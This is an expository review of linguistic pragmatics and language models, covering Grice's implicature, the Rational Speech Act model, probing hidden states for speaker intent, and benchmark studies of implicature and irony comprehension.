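# Whether language models represent what speakers imply rather than what words say

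## What speakers say, what they imply, and what a language model stores

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey things their words do not state. Suppose one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another replies "I wore gloves." The literal reading of the reply, based only on grammar and ordinary word meanings, is that the speaker wore gloves. The intended reading, which is what the speaker meant the hearer to understand, is "no". Almost any hearer will infer this from the reply, the question and the knowledge that gloves prevent fingerprints.

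Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly receive remarks like this, because people hint, joke and make indirect requests when they type to a machine much as they do with each other. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) opens with the gloves exchange and tests whether models can recover the "no". It is harder to determine what happens inside a model that does recover it. Its internal states might encode what the speaker meant, or only the wording that tends to accompany such meanings, and the model's answers can be the same in either case.

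### Grice's theory of implied meaning

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he introduced the word *implicature* for something a speaker conveys without stating it, and tried to explain how listeners work it out.

Grice started from the idea that conversation is a joint effort. People expect each other to follow a *cooperative principle*, contributing whatever the purpose of the talk requires at that point. Grice spelled this out in maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and (Grice was less sure of this half) no more. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Similar expectations apply outside language. Someone mending a car who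 needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

Hearers can work out what a speaker implies because they assume that the speaker follows the maxims. Grice gave a general pattern for this reasoning, and it fits the gloves case well. The speaker's reply that they wore gloves does not directly answer the question, but nothing suggests that they have stopped cooperating. The reply is relevant only if the speaker thinks that the gloves prevented fingerprints. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out, and has done nothing to stop them from drawing that conclusion. So the speaker has conveyed that they left no fingerprints. Hearers rarely go through these steps consciously, but Grice required only that an argument of this kind could replace their intuitive grasp of what was implied.

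The gloves reply carries a *conversational implicature* that depends entirely on its setting. After "What did you wear on the ski trip?", the same three words imply nothing about fingerprints. Other implicatures depend partly on a particular word. "Some athletes smoke", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, usually conveys that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that all did could have said "all". This inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one is a *scalar implicature*. It also depends on the setting. If someone has just asked "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the reply "Some athletes smoke" conveys that the speaker does not know. The same sentence can therefore carry two different implicatures, so any method that infers the implicature from the word "some" alone will sometimes get it wrong.

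An ironic speaker does not mean what the words literally say. In Grice's example, someone whose close friend has leaked a secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal. The remark is so plainly false that the hearers look for a related meaning the speaker could intend, and the most obvious one is the opposite.

An *indirect request* is a request in the form of a question or a statement. "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about an ability, but a dinner guest who answers "Yes" without passing the salt has understood only the literal question. The psychologist Herbert Clark, building on the philosopher John Searle, observed that a speaker can mean both the literal and the indirect reading. For example, "This soup needs salt" may both describe the soup and ask for the salt. Grice's term "implicature" covers only cases where a speaker conveys one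 claim by stating another, so it excludes requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as closely related, as do most researchers who test language models.

A speaker can withdraw an implicature, but not a statement, without contradiction. "I wore gloves, but I took them off to open the safe" is coherent, even though it means the speaker probably left fingerprints. "I wore gloves, but my hands were bare the whole time" is incoherent, because the speaker stated that they wore gloves. Similarly, a speaker can say "Some athletes smoke" and add "Indeed, all do." Grice's explanation is that what a speaker says can be true even if what they imply is false. The implicature depends on an extra assumption about why the speaker said it, and a later remark can remove that assumption.

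Context can also cancel an implication without any remark. If a speaker says that some of the letters had checks inside, the hearer will usually infer that not all did. But this inference makes sense only if the speaker has opened all the letters, and Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) showed that information about what the speaker was able to see can cancel it. Researchers can also use cancellation to test language models, since a model that tracks the intended reading should change its answer after a cancelling remark.

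Grice also noted that an implicature normally depends on the content of what the speaker says, so it survives rephrasing unless the wording itself creates the implication. "My hands were covered the whole time" answers the fingerprint question as well as "I wore gloves" does. So if a model's internal state encodes the intended meaning, it should stay much the same when the reply is paraphrased and change when the same reply answers a different question.

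At least two weaknesses in the theory affect how we should read tests of models. First, implications can be indeterminate. Grice imagines someone saying of a friend in a new bank job that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet." This might hint that the friend is dishonest, or that the colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that what a speaker implies can be an open list of such explanations, whereas a test item usually has a single correct answer. Second, some philosophers, including Wayne Davis, and Ernie Lepore with Matthew Stone, hold that many conversational implicatures are customs that speakers pick up from earlier speakers. If they are right about "some", a model could learn to infer "not all" as a habit of English, without anything resembling reasoning about a speaker. The gloves reply raises a similar worry, since gloves and fingerprints often appear together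 in crime fiction.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In Grice's scheme an implicature either arises or does not, but real hearers are more or less confident about what a speaker implies. The *Rational Speech Act* model was built to capture this, using probabilities to describe how a listener infers meaning by reasoning about why a speaker chose these words over others. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank) and *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) give essentially the same three equations. Here w is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(w) is the listener's degree of belief in w before anyone speaks. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is literally true in w and 0 if it is false.

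Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(w | u) − cost(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every option and divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The literal listener rules out the worlds in which the utterance is false and changes nothing else. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the true world, but weighs this against the effort of producing them. The number α sets how strictly the speaker follows that preference. When α is 0, the speaker picks utterances at random, and as α grows, the speaker almost always picks the best ones. The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer which world would have made this speaker likely to say this.

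In two equally likely worlds, Alex ate either some but not all of the cookies or all of them. The speaker can say "some" or "all". Both have zero utterance cost and α is 1, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to L₀. "Some" is literally true in both worlds, so the literal listener who hears it assigns each world a probability of 0.5. A literal listener who hears "all" assigns the "all" world a probability of 1.

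In the "some but not all" world, the speaker must say "some" because "all" would be false. In the "all" world, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" one time in three. Each world has a prior probability of 0.5, so a listener who hears "some" compares 1 × 0.5 with ⅓ × 0.5 and favors "some but not all" by three to one.

| | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before anyone speaks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
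| Literal listener after "some" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" in this world | 1 | ⅓ |
| Pragmatic listener after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.75 is the scalar implicature, which the model treats as a matter of degree. A stricter speaker, represented by a higher α, strengthens the implicature. The probability is 0.83 when α is 2 and 0.94 when α is 4. It never reaches 1, so the speaker can still add "indeed, all of them" without contradiction.

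The listener's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose the listener starts out 90 per cent sure that Alex ate all the cookies. With α back at 1, hearing "some" raises belief in "some but not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19, so "all" remains more likely. Degen makes this point with a similar example, and adds that early experiments found prior beliefs to have a weaker effect on people's scalar inferences than the equations predict. Prior beliefs also complicate tests of language models, because a model can arrive at the right answer just because that answer was already likely before the speaker said anything.

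The result also depends on which utterances the calculation includes. If the list includes "two" and "three", "some" becomes a poor way to describe two cookies. Modellers have mostly written these lists by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models write them instead. The models reliably proposed suitable alternatives but were weaker at judging them by formal criteria.

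A listener who discards every false utterance can't interpret irony or exaggeration, so Goodman and Frank describe a listener who is also unsure what the speaker is talking about. When told that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, this listener finds the price so unlikely that it seems more plausible that the speaker is expressing feelings about the price. The same approach covers ironic remarks.

Goodman and Frank describe what a listener should conclude but leave open which mental steps produce that conclusion. A language model's answers could therefore match the 0.75 without the model internally simulating a speaker and a literal listener.

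### What a language model computes

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model simply as a probability distribution over the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Nearly all current models turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

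In a language model's lowest layers, the hidden state for the token "gloves" reflects little besides the word itself. In higher layers it also reflects other parts of the text, so "gloves" has a different hidden state after a question about fingerprints than after a question about a ski trip. That difference may include the information that the speaker means "no", but it also includes the fact that the word "fingerprints" appeared a moment earlier. Most of the difficulty in this area comes from separating the two.

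Next-token probabilities also give a simple way to test whether a model recovers an implicature. Ruis and colleagues write the exchange as one sentence, in which Esther asks a question, Juan responds, and the words "which means" are followed by "yes" or "no". The two versions differ in a single word, so the researchers can compare their probabilities directly. If the model gives "no" the higher probability after the reply about gloves, they count the implicature as recovered, even if another word was more likely than both.

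A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Companies usually train it further, on instructions and on human judgements of its answers, before releasing it as an assistant.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model understands what the speaker meant" can stand for at least three claims.

The most modest claim is that the model answers correctly. Behavioural tests can establish this, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have associated gloves with a lack of fingerprints, or it may tend to answer "no".

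A stronger claim is that the model's hidden states encode the intended reading. The usual evidence comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the speaker's intent, from hidden states. The probe's success is weak evidence unless it works on utterances whose wording does not reveal the intent. Even then, the probe may have found information that the model does not use to produce its answer.

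The remaining claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the encoding. To test it, researchers have to alter the hidden state, hold everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Philosophers dispute what more a state must do to count as a representation.

A model's hidden states can contain information about what a speaker wants even when its response doesn't reflect it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked at people who share something with a model, such as a finished project, and want recognition for it. Models often criticise the code instead. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish these senders from those who want an evaluation, and it worked on the hidden states of all six models in the study. Three of the six nevertheless gave the wrong kind of response by default. Someone who looked only at the responses would have concluded that those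 three had missed the intent, while the probe results alone would not have revealed that they responded badly.

### Whether text alone can teach a speaker's intent

Some researchers have argued that models trained only on text cannot learn what speakers mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a link between linguistic form and something outside language, above all *communicative intent*, which is what a speaker wants to get across. Text contains only the form, they argue, so a model has no way to learn the link from text alone, however much it is trained on.

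Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how building one went. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but a stock reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" might still pass. It fails when the islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller add that memorising more replies would not help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world and no stock of responses could cover them all. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, groups the octopus with Searle's Chinese Room, an older thought experiment about a computer that manipulates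 symbols without understanding them. A long tradition builds pragmatics on word meaning, and on that view a system without word meaning cannot have pragmatics either. Gvoždiak also reports a reply from Reto Gubelmann, who grounds meaning in a community's norms for using words, which a model could learn from the traces they leave in text.

Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data that contain more than form, such as sentence pairs that people have labelled for how the sentences relate. Human judgements of a chatbot's answers plausibly count as such data, since they carry information about what users wanted. Base models, which are trained without these judgements, are therefore the cleaner test, and Kwon reports that the probe also recovers the sender's intent from them. That evidence alone would probably not persuade Bender and Koller. They had already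 considered the objection that a network's internal states are meanings, and answered that such states have no interpretation of their own and at most capture a useful reflection of meaning.

Andreas expects language models to learn more than this from text because of how text is produced. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to suit. The training data contain only the words, but the intention helped to cause them, so a system that can infer the intention will predict the next words better. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to work out what else a person who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe, even though hardly anyone holds that belief. Andreas concludes that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of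 the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations influence what the models write.

Andreas illustrated the idea with a toy experiment on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote as that type of author would 89 per cent of the time.

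Alec Radford and colleagues found the same thing in real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. Andreas recounts that one number in the network's hidden state predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and that fixing this number at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

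Andreas and the sceptics disagree less than it might seem. Andreas claims only that models represent agents in a narrow sense, and denies that they are like people in any general way. He says the experiments reveal limited parts of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks. The octopus might well learn that replies like "I wore gloves" go with "no" and still be unable to help someone facing a bear.

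A larger gap separates this evidence from implied meaning. The person who wore gloves implied "no" without saying it. The encyclopedia's writers, however, state their beliefs outright, and a reviewer who calls a blender wonderful states an attitude, so a network could pick up both from what the text says.

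## Testing whether a model recovers an implicature

Esther asks whether Juan can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work." To test a language model on this exchange, researchers have to decide what the model should produce, how to score it, what counts as correct and who marks it. In studies from 2026, models inferred "not all" from "some" anywhere from never to always, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked.

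### Choosing the form of the answer

In the simplest test, the model judges whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The test is easy to mark, but guessing gets half the items right, and it only works for replies that amount to a yes or a no. Ruis and colleagues, who used this format, give an example that doesn't fit it. Esther asks "Can I use your stapler?" and Juan says "Here's the key to my office." He conveys that she may use it, that it is in his office and that the office is locked, but a "yes" captures only the permission.

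Multiple choice leaves room for more meanings. For the party example, the options might be "I can't come", "I have a job to do on Friday" and "I don't enjoy your parties". A model's wrong choices then show what kind of mistake it makes, provided the wrong options are plausible. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) makes them plausible by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation, so that each wrong option is something the same question could convey in another situation. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting by an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right option is "Please close the window." The wrong options include "You should put on a jacket", "I'm offering to turn on the heater" and the literal reading, that the guest wants to know whether the host feels cold.

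A fixed list of interpretations can still leave out a reasonable one. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave two options for the sentence "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board": that she didn't paint it, which was the intended implicature, or that she did. As Kang acknowledges, a reader might conclude that she was able to paint it but that it is unclear whether she did, and neither option fits that reading.

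Free answers avoid the problem and come closest to how people use chatbots. A model playing Esther might reply "What a pity, let's have lunch next week", which treats Juan's remark as a refusal without containing the word "no". But someone has to judge whether each reply reflects the implied meaning.

Results also depend on how the question is worded. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), models had to label sentences "True", "False" or "Neither". Some sentences were true if the word "some" is read literally but not if it means "not all". Without solved examples in the prompt, every model labelled all of these sentences true. The highest rate of any other label was 15 per cent, from Llama 3.1 when it reasoned step by step. Kang instead asked which interpretation the speaker intended, and both chatbots in that study got every "some" item right.

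The two studies tested different models, but they also used different questions. On Grice's account, "Some athletes smoke" is still true if all of them do, so a model that labels it true in that case is right about the literal meaning. To test whether a model recovers the implicature, researchers have to ask it what the speaker meant.

### Comparing probabilities or asking the model

For the party item, a researcher can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "which means no" and "which means yes", or ask "Does Juan mean yes or no?" and read the reply. Comparing probabilities suits base models, which often fail to follow instructions. But companies do not always give access to the probabilities. Ruis and colleagues could not get them for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so they scored those models' written answers.

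Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that a model's probabilities are a better guide to what it knows about language than its answers to questions about sentences. On tasks such as judging grammar, they found that the answers often diverged from the probabilities and were generally less accurate. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) checked whether this also holds for scalar implicature. The test covers 60 pairs of a weaker and a stronger word, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair.

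Cho tested whether models assign a higher probability to "The movie is not excellent" than to "The movie is excellent" after the sentence "The movie is good". Cho also asked the models directly, using three wordings. One asked whether one of the two sentences follows from "The movie is good", and another asked the model to choose between them. The models were small ones from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

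In nearly every condition, the models favoured the implicature more often when Cho asked them than when Cho compared probabilities, the reverse of what Hu and Levy had found for grammar. Scores from the two methods also correlated poorly, from −0.15 to 0.27, so researchers using different methods could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

Both measurements have flaws. "The movie is not excellent" is one word longer than the sentence it is compared with, and an extra word usually lowers a sentence's probability regardless of meaning. Ruis and colleagues avoided this by swapping a single word. In the prompted version, Qwen2 models choosing between two sentences often picked the implicature almost every time, for strong and weak pairs alike. But the implicature is always option 1 in the prompts Cho describes, so a model that always answered "1" would get the same score.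 Shuffling the options would show whether this happened.

People readily go from "some" to "not all", but much less often from "warm" to "not hot", a variation linguists call *scalar diversity*. A model with a perfect score would therefore not be humanlike, so Cho also tested whether each model drew the implicature less often for weaker pairs such as "warm" and "hot". Which method showed this decline more clearly depended on the model. The smallest Flan-T5 model showed a clear decline in its probabilities but only a slight one when asked about single sentences. The larger Qwen2 models showed the opposite pattern.

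Kang's study can't show whether asking models for an answer is a better test of implicature than scoring their probabilities, because it used different models for each method. On the same 36 items, two models scored by probability got 44 and 56 per cent, two that answered in words got 81 and 86 per cent, and people got 92 per cent. The models scored by probability, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, are much older and weaker than the other two, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompt for the newer models also explained what an implicature is. Kang concludes that probabilities fail to capture humanlike pragmatic behaviour, but the older models might have done just as badly if Kang had asked them to answer in words.

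### One correct answer or a spread of human answers

People often disagree about what a speaker implied, and scoring against a single correct answer hides this. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, criticise studies that compare people with models as if every item had one correct interpretation. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) raises the related concern that trying to make a model more pragmatic by pushing it towards the implicature on every item may erase the distinctions people make between words like "some" and "warm".

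One common solution is to drop the items that people disagree about. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same option. This gives a cleaner answer key but removes the cases in which hearers are unsure. It also inflates the human score, because if at least four of five annotators agree on every item, their average can hardly fall below 80 per cent.

Ruis and colleagues kept the ambiguous items in their 600-item test and had five people answer each one. People averaged 86.2 per cent, and the best scored 92. Some of their errors were on items with more than one sensible reading, and others exposed mistakes in the answer key, which a model would have to reproduce to score 100 per cent.

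A more informative test compares the distribution of many human answers with the model's. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) does this with a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for instance, one speaker gave the clue "early winter" for 70, and listeners guessed 76 on average. The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues. The strongest models of early 2025 were about as accurate as people, and their average guesses correlated with human averages at above 0.9, but the human guesses varied more than the models' did.

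Two sets of guesses can have the same average but different spreads, so the researchers also used the *Wasserstein distance*, the least one would have to move the guesses, on average, to turn one spread into the other. Suppose half of the people guess 60 and half guess 90, while a model always guesses 75. The averages match, but every guess would have to move 15 points, so the distance is 15. One could treat the party item the same way by asking 40 people how likely Juan is to turn up. Most would give a low number, but a few might expect him to come after work.

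Models can also make more extreme judgements than people do. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) examined how "even" and "only" affect judgements of someone's ability. People gave average ratings of 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for sentences with "only". The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, and it gave every "only" sentence the top rating. A test of which word suggests more ability would have found no difference between the model and people.

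People can judge interpretations differently when they rate them than when they choose between them. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people preferred one interpretation when they had to choose, but other participants, who rated interpretations separately, mostly did not rate the implied reading clearly above the literal one. The researchers suggest this is because the literal reading is still true. A model's score therefore has to be compared with a human baseline from the same task.

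### Human and model graders

Researchers increasingly use language models to mark free-text answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. This assumes that a model can recognise a good answer, which is a different skill from giving one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested both skills in 14 models, using the same items for each skill.

One of Sieker and Zarrieß's tasks used false *presuppositions*, things a sentence wrongly takes for granted. "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. A model passed as a speaker if its answer rejected the false assumption. It passed as a listener if it correctly classified an answer as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. On one dataset, Mistral-7B passed 2 per cent of the time as a speaker and just over 30 per cent as a listener. They count this as a large advantage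 for listening, but with three labels, 30 per cent is about what guessing would give, and the listener's prompt also stated the false assumption.

The test of small words such as "the" and "a" is more convincing. As speakers, models had to choose the word that suits the context, as in "the sun" rather than "a sun". As listeners, they had to judge whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Qwen3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a listener than as a speaker. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as listeners, so even a model that performs a task perfectly can be unreliable at grading it.

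A correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct answer on the same item either. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64 per cent of the items it judged correctly and for all of the items it misjudged.

Some failures had nothing to do with language. In a logic task, the scoring program could read the format of only 5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements, so the model's accuracy was 5 per cent. None of these tasks involve implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß caution that the pattern may not carry over. Still, it seems sensible to check a model grader against people on a sample of the actual task, and to count unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

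### Scores from GPT-3 to 2026

Ruis and colleagues first released their study in 2022 and added GPT-4 before presenting it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. They took their exchanges from a public dataset by Elizabeth George and Radhika Mamidi and presented each one in six wordings. They also varied how many solved examples came before the question. They mainly wanted to know how *fine-tuning*, the further training a base model receives, affects the result.

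| Kind of training | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Text prediction only | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

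Training on conversations did not help. BlenderBot's score hardly changed with the wording or the number of examples, as one would expect from a model that gives the same answer nearly every time. The best results came from models trained on varied instructions. OpenAI did not publish its training methods, so the clearest evidence comes from comparing Cohere's base model with Cohere-command, the same model after instruction training. With five examples, Cohere-command scored 10 points higher.

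Without examples, the two Cohere models scored almost the same. A single example raised Cohere-command from 60.2 to 72.8 per cent, too large a gain to reflect a new grasp of implicature. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the examples merely showed the model how to answer, and they found that examples with random yes/no labels worked just as well. The model's low initial score is therefore weak evidence of what it could infer.

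GPT-4 reached 86.5 per cent, the human average, when given five worked examples and made to write out its reasoning before answering. One item it had kept getting wrong was the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" with the reply "You can't rely on it." The reply sounds negative but implies that there is a bus. With written reasoning, GPT-4 got this item right in five of the six prompt wordings.

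GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from replies that mean much the same in any setting, such as answering "Some" to "You know all these people?" The two models did about equally well on replies whose meaning depends on the situation, such as turning down a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early". These are closer to Juan's reply about work, and GPT-4 still did considerably worse on them than on the first kind.

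In November 2026, Cao, Korhonen and Liu reported results in *PILAPS* for eight newer models on 718 exchanges from the same dataset, in English and in a Chinese adaptation. They asked the models for the answer directly and switched off or minimised any built-in reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.8 per cent in English and 88.9 in Chinese. Its English score is 4 points above GPT-4's result without examples and level with the human average from the earlier study, although the prompts and the exact set of items differ.

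The other models did much worse in English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.9, both behind the far smaller Qwen3-4B at 75.1. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93 per cent on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about indirect speech, compared with 80 for Qwen3-4B. This suggests that some models have difficulty with something about short yes/no exchanges, and not only with implied meaning.

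People average 86 per cent on this dataset and some of its answers are wrong, so its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Newer tests leave more room for improvement. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81 per cent on another set of conversational implicatures, compared with 91 per cent for people.

DRInQ is harder still. To build it, Arai and Ren gave GPT-4o a question and an intention, such as scolding or offering, and had it write a scene in which the question serves that intention, along with the implied comment. Sixty-two people then worked on the items, and the answer key came from their consensus rather than from GPT-4o. On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In results published in May 2026, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the twelve models, with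 67 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both got 62, and GPT-5 Nano got 45. Asking the models to explain their choice made little difference.

These scores are low partly because of how Arai and Ren chose the hard items. They picked items on which models tended to disagree with the annotators, or on which the annotators disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o had intended. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent.

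When the models erred, they often read too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks sheepishly, "Could you please turn down the volume?" The word "sheepishly" led models to choose an apology for not considering the child's love of music, while people took the remark as a slightly awkward request to turn the music down.

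Arai and Ren conclude that models can write plausible scenes for an implied meaning but often fail to recover the meaning from a scene. Raters found GPT-4o's scenes about as sensible as human ones and more often judged them the more original, but they were less likely to infer the exact comment intended from GPT-4o's scenes. Across the full set, the human consensus matched GPT-4o's intended comment 67 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o picked the consensus 82 per cent of the time. On those figures, GPT-4o is no better at writing implied meanings than at reading them, and it seems to read too much into scenes in both roles.

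### What a high score establishes

A high score shows that a model usually picks the intended reading on items of that kind, in that format and language, but it may not do so elsewhere. Cao and colleagues tested humour, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims, using short scenarios written for the purpose and longer dialogue from television comedies. In English, the eight models averaged 65 per cent on the written scenarios and 50 per cent on the television dialogue, and every model did worse on the dialogue. Across the whole benchmark, the four models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English, while the other four scored 66 per cent in English and 56 per cent in Chinese.

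Despite the drop, at least one model did about as well as people or better. Ten native English speakers scored 66 per cent on the television humour, 85 on the irony and 79 on the broken maxims, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78, 95 and 87. In Chinese, it beat native speakers on humour and irony and came within a point of them on maxims. The samples are small, with 20 items per task, but the results make it hard to argue that current models in general cannot recover implied meanings.

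It is less clear how a model gets its answers. It may not need the speaker's words, since in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates* two models got every "some" item right without seeing the utterance. In the party example, a model that merely links talk of work with refusals would score just as well as one that recovers the implicature, unless the test also includes an item in which Juan says "I have to work, but I'll come straight afterwards."

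## Testing irony, indirect requests and other non-literal speech

Juan's reply about work is literally true and also implies that he isn't coming to the party. An ironic speaker, by contrast, usually means the opposite of what the words state. If every item in a test is ironic, a model can therefore get full marks by reversing whatever it reads, although it would also take every sincere compliment as an insult. A model that reads everything literally would score zero on the same test. If the test had equal numbers of ironic and sincere remarks, both models would score 50 per cent.

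### Four readings of one remark

Several studies of irony in language models use a set of multiple-choice items, later called PragMega, that Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. In one item, which Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) reprint in *(RSA)²*, Lara tries on a dress that is far too long and asks Simon whether it fits. Simon says it must be custom made and is clearly the perfect size and length for her. The model has to choose what Simon means.

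| Option | Kind of answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lara needs a shorter dress | Intended | The model recognised the irony, or it reverses every remark |
| The dress fits well | Literal | The model followed Simon's words but not their clash with the story |
| Simon doesn't like the dress's colour | Word overlap | The model matched the word "dress" and followed neither reading |
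| Simon has to get back to work | Irrelevant | The model is guessing, or can't handle the format |

A single wrong choice may be an accident, so researchers need many items to see a pattern. Hu and colleagues showed each item with its options in five different orders, so that a model couldn't do well just by favouring option 1. They took the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer.

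Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people on items covering seven phenomena: irony, indirect requests, polite lies, metaphor, humour, remarks that break Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences belong together. In one of the maxim items, a woman asks her friend who she was with last night, and the friend replies that the latte is unbelievable. The models ranged from GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

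The smallest models did no better than guessing. The largest did nearly as well as people on some tasks but did worst on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims, where the speaker does something the hearer wouldn't expect. When people erred, they usually picked the literal reading and seldom a distractor. The errors of text-davinci-002 were similar, but it chose the literal reading more often than people did. Two weaker models chose the literal reading more often than the intended one, while GPT-2's choices were spread about evenly. The better models could therefore evidently follow the literal meaning, and mostly failed at inferring what the speaker meant.

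Hu and colleagues also removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most on irony, both for the three best models and for a new group of 30 people. This makes sense, because a father's "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic only if the reader knows that his children are fighting in the back of the car. But the same models did reasonably well on most tasks when the words of the story were shuffled. They may have relied on individual words such as "fighting" without working out who was doing what.

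Some of the irony items are less clear than the dress example. In one, a new student has done poorly in her entrance exam, and a teacher tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." According to the answer key, the teacher means that the student is not very clever. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the literal reading a probability of 0.99. GPT-4o also got the item wrong under all six prompts that Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) compared in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*. But a teacher could say this sincerely, to defend a bright student who had a bad day. Sato and colleagues suspect that people would also find the item hard, and that the story may not give enough context to settle the answer.

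### Sincere remarks as controls

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used 12 short stories, each with an ironic and a sincere version, and asked whether the speaker believed what they had said. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, did slightly better than people. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right but missed some of the ironic ones, so it leaned towards literal readings. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both kinds, which suggests a general difficulty in telling them apart. Without the sincere versions, both models would simply have looked bad at irony.

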